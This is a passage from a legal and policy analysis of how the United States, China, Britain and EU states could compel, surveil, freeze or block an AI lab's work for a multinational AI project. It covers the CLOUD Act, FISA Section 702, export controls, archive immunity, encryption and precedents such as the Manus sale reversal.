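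Constitutional claims would be harder. In 2020 the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. That rule would probably cover a project with its seat in Switzerland. The D.C. Circuit held in 2002 that foreign states are not "persons" protected by the Due Process Clause, so the nine governments could not rely on the clause in that circuit.

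The project itself might do a little better, since it would have its own legal personality and an office in Washington. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors and left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. A similar ruling would give the project a hearing before it lost the lab, but wouldn't by itself prevent the loss.

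Two old cases suggest when the project could claim compensation. In the first, *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate at a good price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for a year and told it not to fill the order. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract.

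In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the US government had requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships being built in the United States, along with the ships themselves. The Supreme Court held that a friendly foreigner was entitled to just compensation like anyone else.

If the government puts its own work ahead of the project's, the project is in a similar position to the steel buyer in *Omnia* and should expect no compensation. If the government takes a model that the project already owns, stored on a server in California, the project is more like the Russian company. The project's ownership makes the model easier to freeze under IEEPA, but it may also be the only thing that would oblige the government to pay for it.

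## Could the home government obtain the project's data from the lab?

A government can demand a copy of a model from any company under its jurisdiction that has one, without taking the model away from its owner. It would usually owe little or no compensation, because American courts treat giving evidence as a public duty rather than a taking of property.

The US government could probably use *compelled disclosure*, a legal demand that a company hand over data it holds or controls, to get most of the data that the lab in the invented example can read, even if the data is in Norway. The project has two better defenses than storing data abroad. It can claim that its archives are immune, but only if it knows about the demand. It can also encrypt its data and keep the keys, but the lab can't train a model on data it can't decrypt.

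### What the lab would have

The lab would hold the model's weights, including the copies it saves at intervals during training, along with the training code, data, logs and records of failed experiments. It would also hold security findings, which would cover jailbreaks of the model and probably flaws that the model had found in other people's software. Any intelligence agency would like to see those flaws before they are fixed.

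Less obviously, the lab would learn about the client's confidential deliberations. Its managers would attend meetings, read draft decisions and exchange emails with delegates from the other nine governments. They might know how those governments planned to vote before the American delegation did.

| What the lab holds | Why the US government might want it | A likely legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To find out what the model can do | Subpoena in a criminal investigation |
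| Training records | To check what technology foreigners have received | BIS's power to demand export records |
| Security findings | To fix or exploit the flaws | Reporting rules under the Defense Production Act |
| The client's deliberations | To learn what the other nine members intend | Foreign-intelligence surveillance |

The government could often get the data just by asking. After the June 2026 order, for example, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models and quick reports of significant jailbreaks. The powers in the table matter when the lab refuses or its contract forbids it to agree.

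### Why storing the data abroad doesn't help much

American courts dealt with this problem in the early 1980s. A federal grand jury in Florida investigating drug and tax offenses subpoenaed the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia for records at its branch in the Bahamas. The bank refused because Bahamian secrecy law forbade the disclosure. A court held the bank in contempt, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 1982.

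In a second case, over records in the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, a court fined the bank $25,000 a day, for a total of $1,825,000. The appeals court upheld that fine too, in 1984. The bank was Canadian, and the grand jury had reached it through an office in Miami. A lab headquartered in California would be in a much weaker position to resist such an order.

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails because they were stored in Dublin. In 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, did not apply to data abroad. The Supreme Court took the case, but before it could rule, Congress made the dispute moot in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which extended the 1986 law to data that providers store abroad.

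The CLOUD Act's central provision, found in the U.S. Code under *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a covered provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. In the law article *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), Peter Swire and colleagues explain that control has replaced location as the deciding factor.

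Federal courts disagree about whether "control" means a legal right to get the data or the practical ability to get it. If the lab's engineers in San Francisco can log in to the Norwegian machines and download the weights, the lab has control under the practical test. If the contract says that the weights belong to the project and the lab may not copy them, the lab has a fair argument that it lacks control under the legal test.

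A Norwegian subsidiary would not help much, since a parent company can normally tell its subsidiary to send it a file. According to the French Senate report *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), the CLOUD Act covers data held by the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

### Whether an AI lab is a covered provider

The CLOUD Act applies to companies that let users send and receive electronic communications, and to companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network. A lab with a public chatbot probably fits at least the second category, because it processes and stores what its users type. If the project's staff used the same chatbot, the lab would probably count as their provider too.

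Training a model for one client is different, because the lab is not offering that service to the public. A court might well treat the lab as an ordinary contractor for this part of its work.

But that would not help the project, because the Stored Communications Act also restricts the government. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant for recent stored messages, so a judge must find probable cause. A grand jury can subpoena an ordinary company's documents without showing probable cause, and the *Bank of Nova Scotia* cases show that such a subpoena can reach records abroad. A lab that proved it was not a provider would therefore lose the warrant protection and still have to produce the data.

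The bigger limit is that warrants and grand jury subpoenas are for investigating crimes. Outvoting the United States is not a crime under American law, so the nine members commit none by doing it, but violating the EAR can be. A prosecutor who suspected an unlicensed transfer would have reason to ask who had seen the code, what the model could do and what the client had requested. BIS also requires exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years and to produce them on request.

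The home government can make some demands without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, how they protected their weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue another as long as the relevant part of the act remained in force.

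These powers would give the government evidence and information. If it wanted to run the project's model for its own purposes, it would more naturally use a priority order or a seizure, though officials who already had a copy might be tempted to run it.

### Who can object on grounds of foreign law

The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand for the contents of communications if three conditions hold:

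- The provider reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States.
- Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".
- The court finds that the interests of justice favor the provider, after weighing the other country's interests among other things.

The provider normally has 14 days to object. A government qualifies only if it has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the act and gives providers similar rights. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but neither Norway nor Switzerland is known to have one.

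The lab could still rely on *comity*, an older doctrine under which judges weigh another country's interests before ordering a company to break that country's law. The Bank of Nova Scotia made this argument and lost. The project could make it too, if it learned of the demand and the court let it intervene. The host states could file briefs, as Ireland did in the Microsoft case.

European law would give the lab an argument against disclosure. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as Richard explains, a foreign order to disclose personal data has no legal force unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. Norway applies this regulation, although it is not in the EU. The article would cover the delegates' emails but not most of the contents of a training log. An American judge could still order the lab to comply, which would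 expose it to a fine in Europe.

### Surveillance under Section 702

Intelligence law is better suited than criminal law to obtaining the client's deliberations. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let the government target non-Americans abroad without a separate court order for each person. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government then directed American providers to help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

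The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community. It selects them by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers.

Under Section 702, the government could target any of the project's foreign staff in Norway and Switzerland if it expected to learn something about foreign affairs or national security. It could not target the lab's American employees, but it would collect their emails to any targeted project engineer. Because Section 702 works through people's accounts, it is much better suited to collecting messages and stored documents than model weights or the lab's own training logs.

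In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that must help. The old definition covered phone companies, the two kinds of provider in the CLOUD Act, and other communication services with access to people's messages. Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except places such as hotels and restaurants. Congress reportedly made the change after the surveillance court ruled that a data-center company fell outside the old definition.

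The Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns against warrantless surveillance, told Congress that the change covers "a dizzying range" of American companies and organizations. Even on a narrower reading, the lab would find it hard to stay outside a definition that includes access to the servers. The American company that supplied its computing power would probably be covered too.

### What Congress did when Section 702 came up for renewal

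Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that Congress first extended it by ten days. Congress later moved the deadline to June 12. Members disagreed about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal then collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to temporarily lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies.

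A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On June 11 the House left for a recess without passing a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The surveillance authority lapsed the next day.

The surveillance continued because the transition rules keep directives in effect until they expire. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court can still hold a company in contempt for ignoring one. According to Sledge, the transition period ends on March 17, 2027.

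In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not restored it by early December. The warrant requirement that reformers want would make little difference to the project's foreign staff, because it would apply only to searches for Americans' communications.

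If Congress does nothing, then after March the government will generally need a separate FISA order for each target. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This is hard to show for an ordinary foreign engineer, but easier for a delegate who works for a foreign government. The definition of "foreign power" also includes bodies that foreign governments direct and control, which might describe a project where nine of the ten members are foreign. US agencies can also collect intelligence abroad under Executive Order 12333 without asking the lab for anything.

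### Gag orders

The lab might be unable to tell its client about any of this. A *gag order* forbids a company to reveal that it has received a demand. The rules depend on the type of demand:

- For subpoenas, warrants and similar orders under the Stored Communications Act, a judge can forbid the provider to tell anyone if disclosure might endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or otherwise seriously harm an investigation.
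- The FBI can use a *national security letter* to demand basic account records, though not the contents of messages, without going to a judge first. It can impose the gag itself, and the company can challenge it in court.
- Section 702 directives require the provider to protect the secrecy of the surveillance, so silence is the normal condition.

A company that receives an ordinary grand jury subpoena can usually tell anyone about it, including its clients. In this respect, the lab's client would be better off if the lab were not a provider.

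Companies can publish only rough figures for the intelligence demands they receive. At a French National Assembly hearing in May 2026, a Google representative said that American rules did not allow the company to discuss FISA requests, and he pointed to its transparency report, which gives a range of 0 to 500 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). That range is somewhat informative for a company with millions of customers, but for a lab whose main client is a single project, it would not show whether the government had never asked for the project's data or had asked every day.

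The lab can challenge a directive in the surveillance court. Yahoo did so in 2008 and lost, after the government had proposed fining it $250,000 a day. Yahoo's users did not learn about the case until years later.

### Whether the immunity of archives follows the data to the lab

Unlike ordinary clients, international organizations have inviolable archives, which means states may not search or demand their documents. The 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations protects documents "belonging to it or held by it", "wherever located". The word "or" suggests that a document the UN owns can remain protected even when someone else holds it.

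The member states of the International Criminal Court were more explicit in their 2002 agreement, which covers the court's documents "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The United States is not a party to that agreement, but a 1945 American statute uses similar words to protect the property and assets of certain international organizations from search, whoever holds them. It also makes their archives inviolable. But the president decides which organizations qualify and can later limit or withdraw the protection.

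Based on these texts, the project has a good argument for withholding from the home government any weights that it owns and the lab only stores. Its argument is poor for the lab's own emails, internal security reports and engineers' notes, unless the contract makes these the project's property too.

Copies that the project sends to the lab are harder to protect. In the late 1980s the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that once an authorized official of the International Tin Council had given a document to an outsider, the outsider's copy was no longer part of the Council's protected archives. Minutes that the project emails to the lab for its information might lose their protection in this way. A file that the lab keeps only on the project's behalf is easier to protect, although no court is publicly known to have decided this question for a cloud company or an AI lab.

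In a 2019 report on cloud computing, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit recommended that UN bodies carry out a full risk analysis before they contract for such services. That is sensible advice, since an organization has to assert its immunity and may not get the chance. By the time the UN went to court to stop further disclosures from its oil-for-food inquiry, a former investigator had already given papers to Congress. If the lab were under a gag order, the project might not even know that its data had been demanded.

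### What Microsoft told the French Senate

Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified before a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing on June 10, 2025, as the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) records. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that the inquiry asked him about data from UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public services. It asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass this data to the US government without French permission.

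Carniaux replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it," according to PPC Land. He said that Microsoft resists requests that are not well founded, and that its reports showed no European company had been affected in recent years. ActuIA quotes the testimony on cases where resistance fails: "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

Microsoft's answer is strong evidence about the law, because the company had strong commercial reasons to give a more reassuring one. It doesn't show that the US government often uses the power against European institutions. At the 2026 hearing, Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said the company had never disclosed a French public-sector client's data to any foreign authority. She also pointed out that the CLOUD Act does not permit bulk access and that a judge must approve demands for content. Her account is more reassuring about criminal investigations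 than about FISA, which has looser rules and greater secrecy.

A ten-state AI project would also be a more attractive target than a French town hall, so the lack of known disclosures to date is only modestly reassuring.

### Encryption with keys held by the client

If only the project has the encryption keys, the lab can hand over only encrypted data. Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services told the Assemblée nationale that a company can legally hand over data only if it has the technical means to access it. Encryption protects stored data well, so the project could safely leave backups, old versions of the weights and archived minutes on American servers. The project would still reveal some information, such as who had logged in, when, and how much data they had moved.

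Encryption would protect the project's data from the home government only if the project kept the keys on its own equipment, run by its own staff. Richard reports that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, does not consider encryption sufficient against foreign disclosure laws, mainly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too.

Weights and data are harder to protect while a model is being trained or run, because the chips need them unencrypted. Engineers also need to read logs, test half-trained versions and find out why a run has failed. Computing on encrypted data is possible in principle, but the known methods are far too slow for a frontier model.

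| Stage | What the lab can see | What a demand could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, with the project holding the keys | Scrambled files and access records | Access records |
| Training | Code, data, logs and intermediate weights | Nearly everything |
| Running the finished model on the lab's machines | Weights, and usually questions and answers | The weights and whatever the lab has kept |
| Running it on the project's machines, with the lab locked out | Nothing new | Only what the lab kept from earlier |

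Some recent chips offer partial protection through *confidential computing*. They decrypt data only inside a protected part of the hardware and let the owner of the keys verify which software is running there. This could let an American data center run the finished model without its staff seeing the weights. It helps less during training, because the lab writes the software and needs to see the results. The main suppliers of these chips are also American, so the project would rely on other companies with the same home government.

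The government might order the lab to save a readable copy the next time the project unlocked the weights. Section 702 directives can require technical assistance as well as data. In criminal cases, it is less clear how much assistance the government can require. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

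French officials have pushed cloud companies toward a more thorough solution. For its most sensitive data, the government uses services that meet a standard called SecNumCloud, which requires immunity from foreign disclosure laws. One qualified service, S3NS, runs on Google's technology, but the French company Thales operates it. Google told the Assemblée nationale that it has only an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. Qualified services cost about 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones, according to Richard.

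The project could copy this arrangement by having its own engineers run the model while the lab supplied only the technology. The lab would then hold much less of the project's data. But the lab would have to give those engineers the weights and the know-how to run them, which is the transfer the US government originally objected to.

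## Do China, Britain and the European Union have the same reach over their companies?

A project that wanted to avoid American law could hire a lab from another country, such as DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France, but that lab would be subject to its own government. China's powers over its companies are at least as broad as those of the United States, and its courts do much less to check them. Britain has fewer export rules that would cover an AI model, but its ministers can block the transfer of almost any valuable technology on security grounds. In the European Union most of the power belongs to the member states, and a European lab would probably face the least interference if it worked for a client in Norway or Switzerland.

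### What a Chinese lab may share with foreigners

The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers goods, technologies and services with both civil and military uses, along with related technical data. Companies need a license to send a controlled item out of China. Chinese citizens and organizations also need one to provide such an item "to a foreign organization or foreigner", and the wording does not limit this requirement to transfers made in China.

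China's rule resembles the US deemed-export rule but depends on the nationality of the person sharing the technology. On a literal reading, a Chinese engineer who explains a controlled method to a Norwegian colleague in Oslo is exporting it.

The government can also extend the law to unlisted items. With the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, officials can control an item for up to two years. They can also notify an exporter that an item may endanger "national security or interest", and the exporter must then apply for a license. This notice closely resembles an is-informed letter, but its grounds are broader than those the US Commerce Department cited in June 2026.

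A lab can ask officials to reconsider a refusal, but the National People's Congress made the officials' second decision final, so the lab cannot appeal to a court. The foreign recipient must promise not to pass the item to a third party without the Chinese government's consent. The project might therefore need its permission to share the lab's technology with one of the project's own members.

A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. In August 2020 China's commerce and science ministries added several AI entries, including personalized recommendation systems and interactive interfaces that understand speech. Many observers saw this as a response to US pressure to sell TikTok. A company that wants to export a restricted technology must get preliminary approval before substantive negotiations, so Beijing could stop a contract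 with the project before the two sides discuss terms. It is unclear whether the entry on interfaces covers a general-purpose language model.

These rules would matter less for models that are already public. Several Chinese labs publish their weights, which the project could download without hiring anyone. The project would need a contract, and probably Beijing's approval, for unreleased models and the know-how behind them.

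### How China reversed the sale of Manus

Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out complex tasks on its own, began in Beijing and moved to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion. Meta said most of the staff were in Singapore, and that after the sale Manus would have no Chinese owners and no operations in China.

China opened an investigation into Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. In March it barred two of Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On April 27 China's top planning agency prohibited the purchase and told all the parties to withdraw. Its statement was one line long and gave no detailed reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).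 By then Manus's website described the company as part of Meta.

Meta said the deal had fully complied with the law, but reversed it. At the start of June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). By early September, the founders were running Manus as an independent company again (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

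Manus is the closest real case to a lab trying to escape its home state by moving abroad. It had moved its headquarters and most of its staff and been sold to Meta, but China still got the sale reversed. This was partly because two of the founders were in China when the government wanted to keep them there, and because Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. China would find it harder to recall a lab whose leaders stayed abroad and whose client earned nothing from China.

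*PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, infers from the case that Chinese regulators will look more at where a technology was developed and how it left the country than at where the company is incorporated. The regulation it analyzes, State Council Order 837, took effect on July 1, 2026, and gives regulators a firmer legal basis by letting them review and unwind outbound investments that may affect national security, including later sales of assets abroad. Freshfields warns that moving Chinese technology into a Singapore holding company itself counts as an outbound investment.

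A Chinese lab's work under a simple service contract, for a fee, might not count as outbound investment. In Sinocism's *State Council Regulations on Outbound Investment*, a translation of the order's first articles, an investor has to gain ownership, control or similar rights in something abroad. A lab that received a share of the project's model would probably meet this definition. But the order also restates the ban on exporting controlled technology, and Freshfields reads that part as applying even without any investment.

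### Whether Chinese researchers can travel

Order 837 lists several ways people can carry controlled technology abroad, including "dispatching technical personnel across borders" and training foreigners, as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A Chinese lab could therefore need a license if it sent engineers with knowledge of controlled technology to the data center in Norway.

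The engineers might also be unable to leave. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must get official approval before travelling abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that Beijing has long held the passports of academics and of executives at state-owned companies, but that the focus on AI and the inclusion of private companies are new. The restrictions reportedly cover founders, researchers and executives, though nobody outside the government seems to know exactly who needs approval. These accounts come from a single Bloomberg report, but the exit bans on Manus's founders make it easier to believe.

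The United States has no similar general rule for AI researchers. An American engineer can normally fly to Oslo without government permission, although export law may limit what the engineer can teach there.

### Whether a Chinese lab could refuse to help its intelligence services

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is probably the most disputed Chinese rule in this area. Tanner (2017) translates it in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* as requiring organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Article 16 lets officials enter restricted areas and "read or collect relevant files", according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

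Tanner argues that the law creates an affirmative duty to assist with intelligence gathering. It does not expressly allow anyone to refuse and provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over one. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help, but "organizations" probably still includes companies.

In a 2018 submission to the US Federal Communications Commission, Huawei's lawyers argued that Chinese law does not let the government make a company plant backdoors in its equipment. Others who read the law narrowly point to the words "according to law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organizations. The legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that the wording matters little if a company has no realistic way to resist the government.

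Clarke's point seems the most important for an international client, which needs to know whether the lab could refuse its government. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argues that it could not, because China has no independent courts to review state access to data and no reporting that would reveal it. Cory accepts that public evidence does not settle whether Beijing deliberately uses its companies to collect data abroad.

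Beijing may also use these powers sparingly on its best labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China has little need to seize a lab because it can steer one in so many other ways, from computing allocations to licensing, and that heavy-handed control could drive away the researchers it depends on. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, unlike some American competitors. These are reasons to expect restraint in ordinary times, but they would give the project little protection in a serious dispute.

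The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) adds to the government's access to data and restricts everyone else's. Article 35 requires organizations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. Those agencies must first complete "strict approval formalities", but these are internal to the government.

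Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities "without the approval of the competent authorities". Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). The Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021) thinks the foreign authorities could include US courts and any part of the US executive branch, such as the Justice Department.

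### What Britain could do

Britain controls exports under the Export Control Act 2002 and an order from 2008. A lab needs a license to send listed technology abroad electronically, but as of late 2025 the list had no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models. Britain also has no general deemed-export rule, so a British lab could let foreign colleagues in its London office read controlled code without a license, unless it knew or had reason to suspect that the technology was for weapons of mass destruction abroad. If the lab in the invented example were British, its 300 foreign employees could probably keep working.

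The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is a bigger obstacle for the project. It covers company takeovers, but also assets such as source code, algorithms, trade secrets and other information of economic value. If the government reasonably suspects a risk to national security, it can review a deal that gives someone the right to use such an asset, or to use it more than before. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

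A contract that gave the project the right to use a British lab's weights would fit the same description. Ministers could block it, attach conditions or order the parties to undo it. They can intervene up to five years after a deal, but must start within six months of learning about it. The act would apply even to weights held in Norway if someone used them in connection with activities in Britain. It would not stop an engineer from resigning and joining the project, because nobody gains control of an asset when a person changes jobs.

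The lab could challenge the decision in the High Court, normally within 28 days, but would be unlikely to succeed. In 2024 the court rejected the first such challenge, by an investment company that the government had ordered to sell a broadband provider, and gave ministers wide latitude to judge security risks.

Britain relies on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 for access to data. A *technical capability notice* under the act requires a communications company to maintain the ability to hand over data, which can include removing its own encryption. A minister issues the notice, a senior judge must approve it, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

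The best-known example involves a foreign company, Apple. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups belonging to users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new notice, limited to British users.

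Britain apparently narrowed its demand after Apple's home government objected. A British lab would have no foreign home government to object on its behalf, though the project's other members might. The notices are also designed for communications, so they are better suited to demanding the client's messages and stored files than to demanding a model. Google DeepMind is a London company and would be directly subject to British law, but the United States could put pressure on its American parent.

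### What the European Union leaves to its members

EU Regulation 2021/821 gives member states a common list of controlled items, but national authorities decide on the licenses, so a French lab applies in France. Exports include sending technology electronically to someone outside the EU, making it available to them online, and describing it to them over the phone. Sharing technology between France and Germany is not an export, and needs a license only if the technology is on a short list of very sensitive items.

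The project's location would help, because a standing EU authorization lets companies export most listed items to a few friendly countries, including Norway, Switzerland, Japan, Britain and the United States. A French lab could therefore send the project most kinds of listed technology after some paperwork. As of late 2025, model weights were not on the EU list.

A member state can add its own controls for reasons of public security. The Netherlands did this in 2023 for some machines that make advanced chips, and the rule took effect almost six months after the government announced it. Authorities can also require a license from a single exporter by notifying it, but mainly when an item might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, military uses in embargoed countries or abusive surveillance. A European lab would therefore probably get more warning than the 90 minutes Anthropic had.

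Nothing in the regulation matches the US deemed-export rule. The closest provision covers technical help that a European company gives to a resident of a non-EU country who is visiting the EU. The company needs a license only if the help relates to a listed item intended for one of a few weapons-related uses. This provision would not cover help given to a foreign researcher who lives in Paris and works for a French lab.

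These rules do not limit everything a member state can do, because the EU treaties leave national security to each country. In 1982, for example, France used its power to requisition a company's work to make Dresser France deliver its compressors. Member states also make the final decisions on foreign takeovers. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that they review their companies' investments abroad in AI, chips and quantum technology, but the recommendation was not binding. An EU lab could therefore still receive a security order from a national government, such as France's or Germany's, rather than from the EU.

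### How the systems compare

| Home state | What triggers its power | Whom it reaches abroad | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An export rule, a letter to one company, a priority order or a declared emergency | US companies and citizens, and anyone holding US-origin technology | Whether the order was lawful, with deference on security |
| China | An export of controlled technology, an outbound investment, or a security or intelligence demand | Chinese companies and citizens, foreign recipients, and companies with Chinese roots | Very little; a license refusal is final after internal review |
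| Britain | An export of listed technology, a risky transfer of assets or an approved notice | British companies, buyers of assets linked to Britain, and foreign firms that serve British users | Whether the decision was lawful, with deference on security |
| EU member state | An export of listed technology, a national control or a national security law | Mainly companies established there | Whether the decision was lawful; EU courts can interpret the shared rules |

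### When an American lab and a Chinese lab work for the same client

Suppose China joins the example project as its eleventh member, and the client hires a Chinese lab alongside the American one. The American lab trains the model, and the Chinese lab contributes a method that makes training cheaper. Engineers from both labs work together in Norway.

If the Commerce Department sends the American lab another letter like the one of June 2026, the lab has to keep its technology from every foreign person, including the Chinese engineers, and shuts them out the same day. Beijing could respond under Decree 835, which the State Council published on April 13, 2026. The decree bars anyone from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign measure that Beijing has identified as "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states'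 unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

The American lab would then have one government ordering it to exclude the Chinese engineers and another forbidding it to obey. The Chinese lab could sue the American lab in a Chinese court for any losses, and Chinese officials could freeze its assets in China or ban Chinese companies from dealing with it. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) interprets the decree as offering exemptions only to Chinese citizens and organizations, so the American lab would be unable to ask for one.

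The American lab would almost certainly obey Washington, and China's legal argument would be fairly weak. Officials applying the decree must consider whether the foreign government has a real connection to the conduct, and the United States plainly has one when it gives an American company an order about American code. The project itself would be in a more awkward position, because China is a member and managers who cancelled the Chinese engineers' passwords could be helping to carry out the order.

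China has used these powers cautiously so far. By late August 2026 its Ministry of Justice had made two findings under the decree, both about EU investigators seeking information from Chinese companies, according to *State Council Decree 835*, by the law firm CMS. It was not publicly known to have ordered any particular company to disobey a foreign government. In May, however, the commerce ministry used older rules to forbid Chinese companies and citizens to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refiners, as Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains.

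A conflict over records might come sooner. BIS could make a license depend on information about the Chinese engineers, such as where they had worked and what code they had seen. China's Export Control Law forbids anyone in the country from giving foreigners export-control information that may endanger national security or interests. Article 36 might also apply if BIS counts as a law-enforcement authority. The Chinese lab could not safely answer without Beijing's approval, and BIS could refuse the license if it got no answer.

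The finished model would be even harder to handle, because it would combine the work of both labs. The United States could forbid the project to give it to China if it contained controlled American technology, and China could forbid the project to give it to Japan if it contained controlled Chinese technology. Because either government could block a transfer, a member might have to wait for licenses from two governments that distrust each other.

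The two governments could also make demands that do not conflict. Each could order its own lab to hand over a copy of the weights, and both labs could comply without telling the client. The US government would have to assume that anything the American lab shared with the Chinese lab might reach Chinese intelligence, and BIS could refuse a license for that reason alone before the work began.

The client could avoid some of these problems by keeping the two labs' work separate, or by using only methods the Chinese lab had already published. But either choice would remove much of the reason for hiring both labs.

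## What happened when governments reached contractors of earlier international projects?

No AI lab has yet had to choose between an international client and its own government, but companies working on satellites, rockets and UN sanctions have faced similar choices. In four well-documented cases between the 1960s and 2005, US authorities pressured a company or person working for an international project. The authorities mostly got what they asked for, though sometimes slowly or only in part.

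| Client | Who worked for it | What the US authorities did | What the client wanted | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–1979 | Comsat, a US company | Told Comsat what positions to take | A manager that answered to every member | The United States at first, the other members in the end |
| A Chinese state launch company, 1996 | Engineers from Loral and Hughes, two US companies | Stopped their work and later fined the companies | Advice on a crash that would satisfy insurers | China kept the advice, and the companies paid for it |
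| Sea Launch, a private venture, 1998 | Boeing | Suspended Boeing's license for 65 days and fined it | To keep to its launch schedule | The United States set the terms, and the project resumed |
| The United Nations, 2004–2005 | Four European companies and an American investigator | Subpoenaed documents | To decide for itself what to release | Congress got most contractors' files, but few of the UN's own |

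### Comsat and Intelsat

Intelsat began in August 1964 as a joint venture to build one global network of communications satellites. At first it had no technical staff of its own. Comsat, a private American company, bought and ran the satellites as Intelsat's manager.

A 1999 U.S. Senate report explains that Congress created Comsat, a private company, by statute to carry the private investment risk and to serve as the American signatory, the body that held the country's share in Intelsat and voted on its behalf. That share started at 61%. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes and some from other members, so Comsat could block them but not make them alone. As Intelsat's manager, it also prepared many of the proposals on which it voted.

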